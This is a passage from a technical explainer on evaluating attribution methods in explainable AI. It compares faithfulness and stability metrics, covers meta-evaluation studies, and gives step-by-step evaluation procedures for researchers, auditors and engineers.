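| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 83.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 80.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 83.7% |
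| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 89.5% |

Integrated gradients ranks first on deletion but second to last on ROAD. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation is −0.33 between deletion and ROAD, and 0.90 between ROAD and insertion. Deletion and ROAD both remove the top-ranked pixels and differ mainly in what they replace them with, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

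*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes every faithfulness test by three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments. When tests conflict, a researcher can find out what the winner depends on by changing one choice at a time, starting with the fill, and seeing which change flips the ranking.

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, giving 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks for occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods did so in only about 27% of cases. One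 attention-based method ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last on another.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting both the average rank and its spread. The spread is useful, but the average depends on which metrics are included. On the three-dimensional scans, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically. Counting that ranking once instead of three times would move the same attention method from second place to fifth. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) also reports highly correlated, possibly redundant results among 14 metrics.

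Klein and colleagues' overall recommendation from their benchmark is Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs. They write that it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness. That holds reasonably well for images and scans, but on point clouds its average ranks were 8.0 and 7.5 out of 14, no better than the middle. Metrics can also be misleading when they agree. The three complexity metrics agreed closely, and all rated Grad-CAM's compact regions as more complex than scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues suspect this is because all three treat each pixel separately.

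### Measuring stability

A stability test asks how much an explanation changes when it shouldn't. Honegger's stability axiom compares explanations of different objects, but most stability tests repeat the explanation of one input or change that input slightly. Yeh and colleagues proposed the standard measure of the second kind, Max-Sensitivity. If $a(x)$ is the attribution vector for input $x$,

$$\text{Max-Sensitivity} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\|$$

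Avg-Sensitivity replaces the maximum with an average over $m$ random inputs $y_j$ within the same radius $r$:

$$\text{Avg-Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|a(y_j) - a(x)\|$$

Software estimates the maximum from random inputs as well, so it can miss the worst case.

For the failing machine and a radius of 0.1, the gradient has a Max-Sensitivity of 0, because it is $(2, 2, -1)$ for all readings within that radius. The Shapley values change by up to 0.23, because they grow with the readings. But the gradient changes abruptly where temperature and vibration sum to 1. It is $(2, 2, -1)$ at $(0.52, 0.5, 2)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ at $(0.48, 0.5, 2)$, a change of 2.83. This instability is faithful, because the network's output starts to depend on temperature and vibration when their sum passes 1.

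Scores for different methods are also hard to compare because explanations differ in range and magnitude, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would make a method look 1,000 times more stable. A fair comparison requires putting the explanations on a common scale, for example by rescaling each vector to length 1.

### How much of a ranking to trust

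Methods that rely on random sampling can change even when the input stays the same. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explain each prediction 50 times and estimate the distribution of every feature's scores. They then measure how well the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features separate:

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

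The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distances from each other all reach a chosen threshold.

Suppose that over many runs, the size of temperature's attribution is spread evenly between 3.1 and 3.5, oil pressure's between 1.8 and 2.2, and vibration's between 1.6 and 2.0. The distance between temperature and pressure is 1, and the distance between pressure and vibration is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.9, the ranking is 2-stable. Yet vibration would rank above pressure in one run out of eight, so second place is not reliable. The definition compares the top features only with each other, so a user should also compare the last of them with the next feature down.

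The measure can also be too strict, because it describes single runs. If the user averages 50 runs, the gap of 0.2 between pressure and vibration is almost nine times its standard error, so the order of the averages is practically certain.

Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE and random attributions on four datasets, using 50 predictions from each. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, SHAP was more stable than LIME for every prediction on two of the datasets. On heart disease data, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in 74% of cases, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP in 36%, with ties counted for both. These results depend on the threshold and the number of samples per explanation, so a high $k$ is a useful check but not a formal guarantee.

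*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each feature an interval of SHAP values to reflect uncertainty about the values in a tree's leaves. If one feature's lowest value is above another's highest, their order is certain within the assumed uncertainty. If the intervals overlap, the method may still support a coarser ranking in tiers, which is often all a user needs. In the example above, temperature would come first, with pressure and vibration together below it.

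### Stable but wrong

An attribution that gave every machine the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ would have a Max-Sensitivity of 0 and never vary between runs, but it would give no information about why one machine is failing and another is not. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a constant explanation is optimal for sensitivity, so they pair the measure with infidelity.

This attribution would fail the clustering test, because all its vectors would fall into one cluster and the adjusted Rand index would be zero. But an attribution that only encodes the predicted class would get a perfect clustering score and be perfectly stable except near the boundary between the classes. An attribution can therefore pass both tests without containing any information about which readings mattered.

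An explanation can become more stable without becoming less faithful. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging attributions over nearby inputs lowers sensitivity and, if the averaging is moderate, can lower infidelity too. According to Sarpong and Commey, the conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing it in the neighbourhood around that point. For example, where temperature and vibration sum to 1, averaging the gradient over both sides gives about $(1, 1, -1)$, which matches the network's gradient on neither side but is a fair summary of the two.

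### Testing the tests

The scores from a test of explanations should change when someone ruins the explanation and stay the same when a change doesn't matter. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turn this into a procedure in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They add noise to the input or the model's weights. If the prediction stays the same, the test's scores and its ranking of methods should too. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. They average four such checks to rate each test from 0 to 1.

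On ImageNet photographs, ten tests scored between 0.48 and 0.70. None reached 1, partly because one of the four checks uses a p-value as its score, and p-values average only about 0.5 even when the noise has no systematic effect.

The overall score can also hide a serious problem. Max-Sensitivity scored 0.61, but when strong noise disrupted the weights, the intact model's explanations scored as more stable in only 2.3% of comparisons, so the metric reacted strongly but in the wrong direction. The disrupted model may have responded less to its input, which would have made its explanations more stable. Either way, low sensitivity could not distinguish a working model from a disrupted one.

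Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity on cases where they considered the right answer known. For exact explanations of a decision tree, both measures gave the expected 0. For explanations made of random noise, the expected value was 1, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, which would mean almost perfect stability. Miró-Nicolau et al. conclude that both measures are unreliable.

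The second result is hard to interpret, because neither measure has a maximum of 1. Two independent noise maps of 100 pixels would be about 14 apart under the published formulas, so random explanations should have scored far above 1. Rescaling, or reusing the same noise for neighbouring inputs, could produce such low scores. Independent noise would differ just as much between nearby inputs as between distant ones, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low scores to the restriction to nearby inputs. The experiment is still a good reason to run random explanations through one's own software before trusting its stability scores.

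Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which of six metrics detected the damage. Infidelity failed to detect shuffling, and the two metrics that reward short, concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores. The second result is less surprising, since $(0, 2, 0)$ is simpler than $(3, 1, -2)$ no matter how wrong it is. Simplicity scores can help choose between explanations that have passed a faithfulness test, but they can't replace that test.

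Their own metric averages the attributions for each value of a feature, adds up these averages, and measures how well the sums predict the model's output on new data. It doesn't capture interactions. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$, each feature's exact Shapley value averages zero at every value of that feature, so the sums are all zero and can't predict the output.

### Stability and sensitivity to the class

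Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, separate the stability of an explanation from its sensitivity to the class being explained, which the DFKI catalogue calls class-discriminativeness. For one input, they put the attributions for each class in a column of a matrix and divide each column by its sum. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ show how strongly it can stretch a vector of class scores in different directions. A small $\sigma_1$ limits how much noise the explanation can amplify, so they use $1/\sigma_1$ for stability. The combined size of all the singular values measures sensitivity to the class, and the overall score is

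$$\text{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}{\sigma_1}$$

Suppose a model has two classes, each depending on its own feature. The correct matrix has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both singular values are 1, and the score is 1.41. An attribution that always divides the credit equally has both columns equal to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its singular values are 1 and 0, so it is just as stable but scores only 1. The score therefore detects explanations that ignore the class, but not ones that credit the wrong feature for each class, because swapping the two features in the correct matrix leaves the singular values and the score unchanged.

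Maess and colleagues varied $\gamma$, a setting of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Higher values made the maps more stable but less specific to the class. On ImageNet, their score was best at 0.04, while a deletion test and a measure of noise both gave their best results at about 0.3. They describe the maps at that value as insensitive to the class. Choosing $\gamma$ by the deletion test or the noise measure alone could give a clean map that barely depends on which class the user asks about.

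### Stability of a model or of a method

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and used the Jaccard similarity of the highlighted regions to compare the heat maps before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times.

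With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.69 to 0.64. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the reported "complete" reversal affected only the top two networks. Two methods and three networks are too few to show which architectures are generally stable.

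The toy network shows that their main point holds without these numbers. For the same model and machine, the gradient had a Max-Sensitivity of 0 and the Shapley values had one of 0.23. Someone who always uses the same method can still measure its stability on their model, but the result may not hold for another method.

### Choosing a property first

It helps to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a metric. Dembinsky and colleagues labelled their 41 groups of metrics by seven desired properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They also classified metrics by the type of explanation and by how much context the evaluation involves. No explanation has to pass tests from all 41 groups, but two tests from different groups usually provide more evidence than several versions of the same removal test. The three users below need different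 properties, so they should choose different tests.

### A researcher comparing methods

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether integrated gradients or SHAP explains a machine-failure classifier more faithfully. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the target output and the reference input, so that both methods answer the same question.
2. Repeat the explanations with new random seeds, and increase the number of samples until the variation between runs is much smaller than the difference between the methods.
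3. Randomise the model's weights, and reject a method if its signed attributions hardly change.
4. Train a similar model that must rely on a planted feature, and check how much credit each method gives that feature.
5. Run insertion and deletion tests on the original model with several fill values, including random rankings and shuffled attributions as controls.

The researcher should drop any removal test that rates shuffled attributions as highly as the real ones. If SHAP does better on the planted feature and under every remaining fill, the researcher has a good case for choosing it. If the better method changes with the fill, neither method is better in general, and averaging the ranks would hide this. The choice then depends on which fill best represents a missing reading in practice.

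*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) follows a similar order with a model that has 13 educational features. It first checks whether the ranking stays the same across repeated runs, then removes the top features and retrains. It also removes all the features in a theme, such as difficulty, which is a good idea when features are redundant, like the two thermometers.

### An auditor looking for a spurious cue

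An auditor might want to know whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on the text markers that hospitals add to images. For this purpose, finding the cue matters more than choosing the best attribution method. The auditor should start by training a copy of the model that must use planted markers, some of them faint. Any method that misses the faint markers is unsuitable for this audit, even if it does well on deletion tests.

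The auditor then explains the real model with the remaining methods, clusters the heat maps within each predicted class, and inspects many images from each cluster. The auditor should investigate the markers even if only one method highlights them. Stability has low priority because a method can miss the same marker every time.

Editing the images then settles the question. If covering the marker changes 40 of 200 predictions, while covering an equally large patch elsewhere changes 3, the model relies on the marker, even if most attribution methods missed it. If both edits change about 40 predictions, the covering itself is disrupting the model, and the auditor needs a more realistic edit. If the heat maps reveal no suspicious cue, how reassuring that is depends on how many of the planted markers the method found. A method that found only half of the faint ones can't rule out a faint marker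 in the real data.

### An engineer monitoring one model

An engineer who uses attributions to monitor a deployed model should keep the method, its settings and the reference input fixed, because changing any of these could alter the attributions even when the model and its data haven't changed. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the method's top features affect the output more than random ones do, so the engineer should check this once with a removal test before relying on the method.

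Next, the engineer should compare repeated runs to see how much the attributions vary. If temperature's attribution for one machine has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, a change of 0.1 in a single explanation could easily be noise. Averaging over 100 machines reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, so a change of 0.1 in the average deserves attention. The engineer should also measure Max-Sensitivity with a radius that matches the sensors' normal error. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the method is bad, because the model itself may react sharply to small changes. The engineer can check this by comparing the model's outputs for the same altered readings.

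To find the cause of a later change, the engineer can keep a fixed set of old readings and recompute their attributions each week. If these stay the same while the attributions for new machines shift, the incoming data have changed. If the attributions for the old readings shift by more than the sampling noise and nobody has retrained the model, the software or its settings have probably changed. After retraining, a shift on the old readings may mean that the new model uses different features, so the engineer should repeat the removal test before trusting the new attributions.
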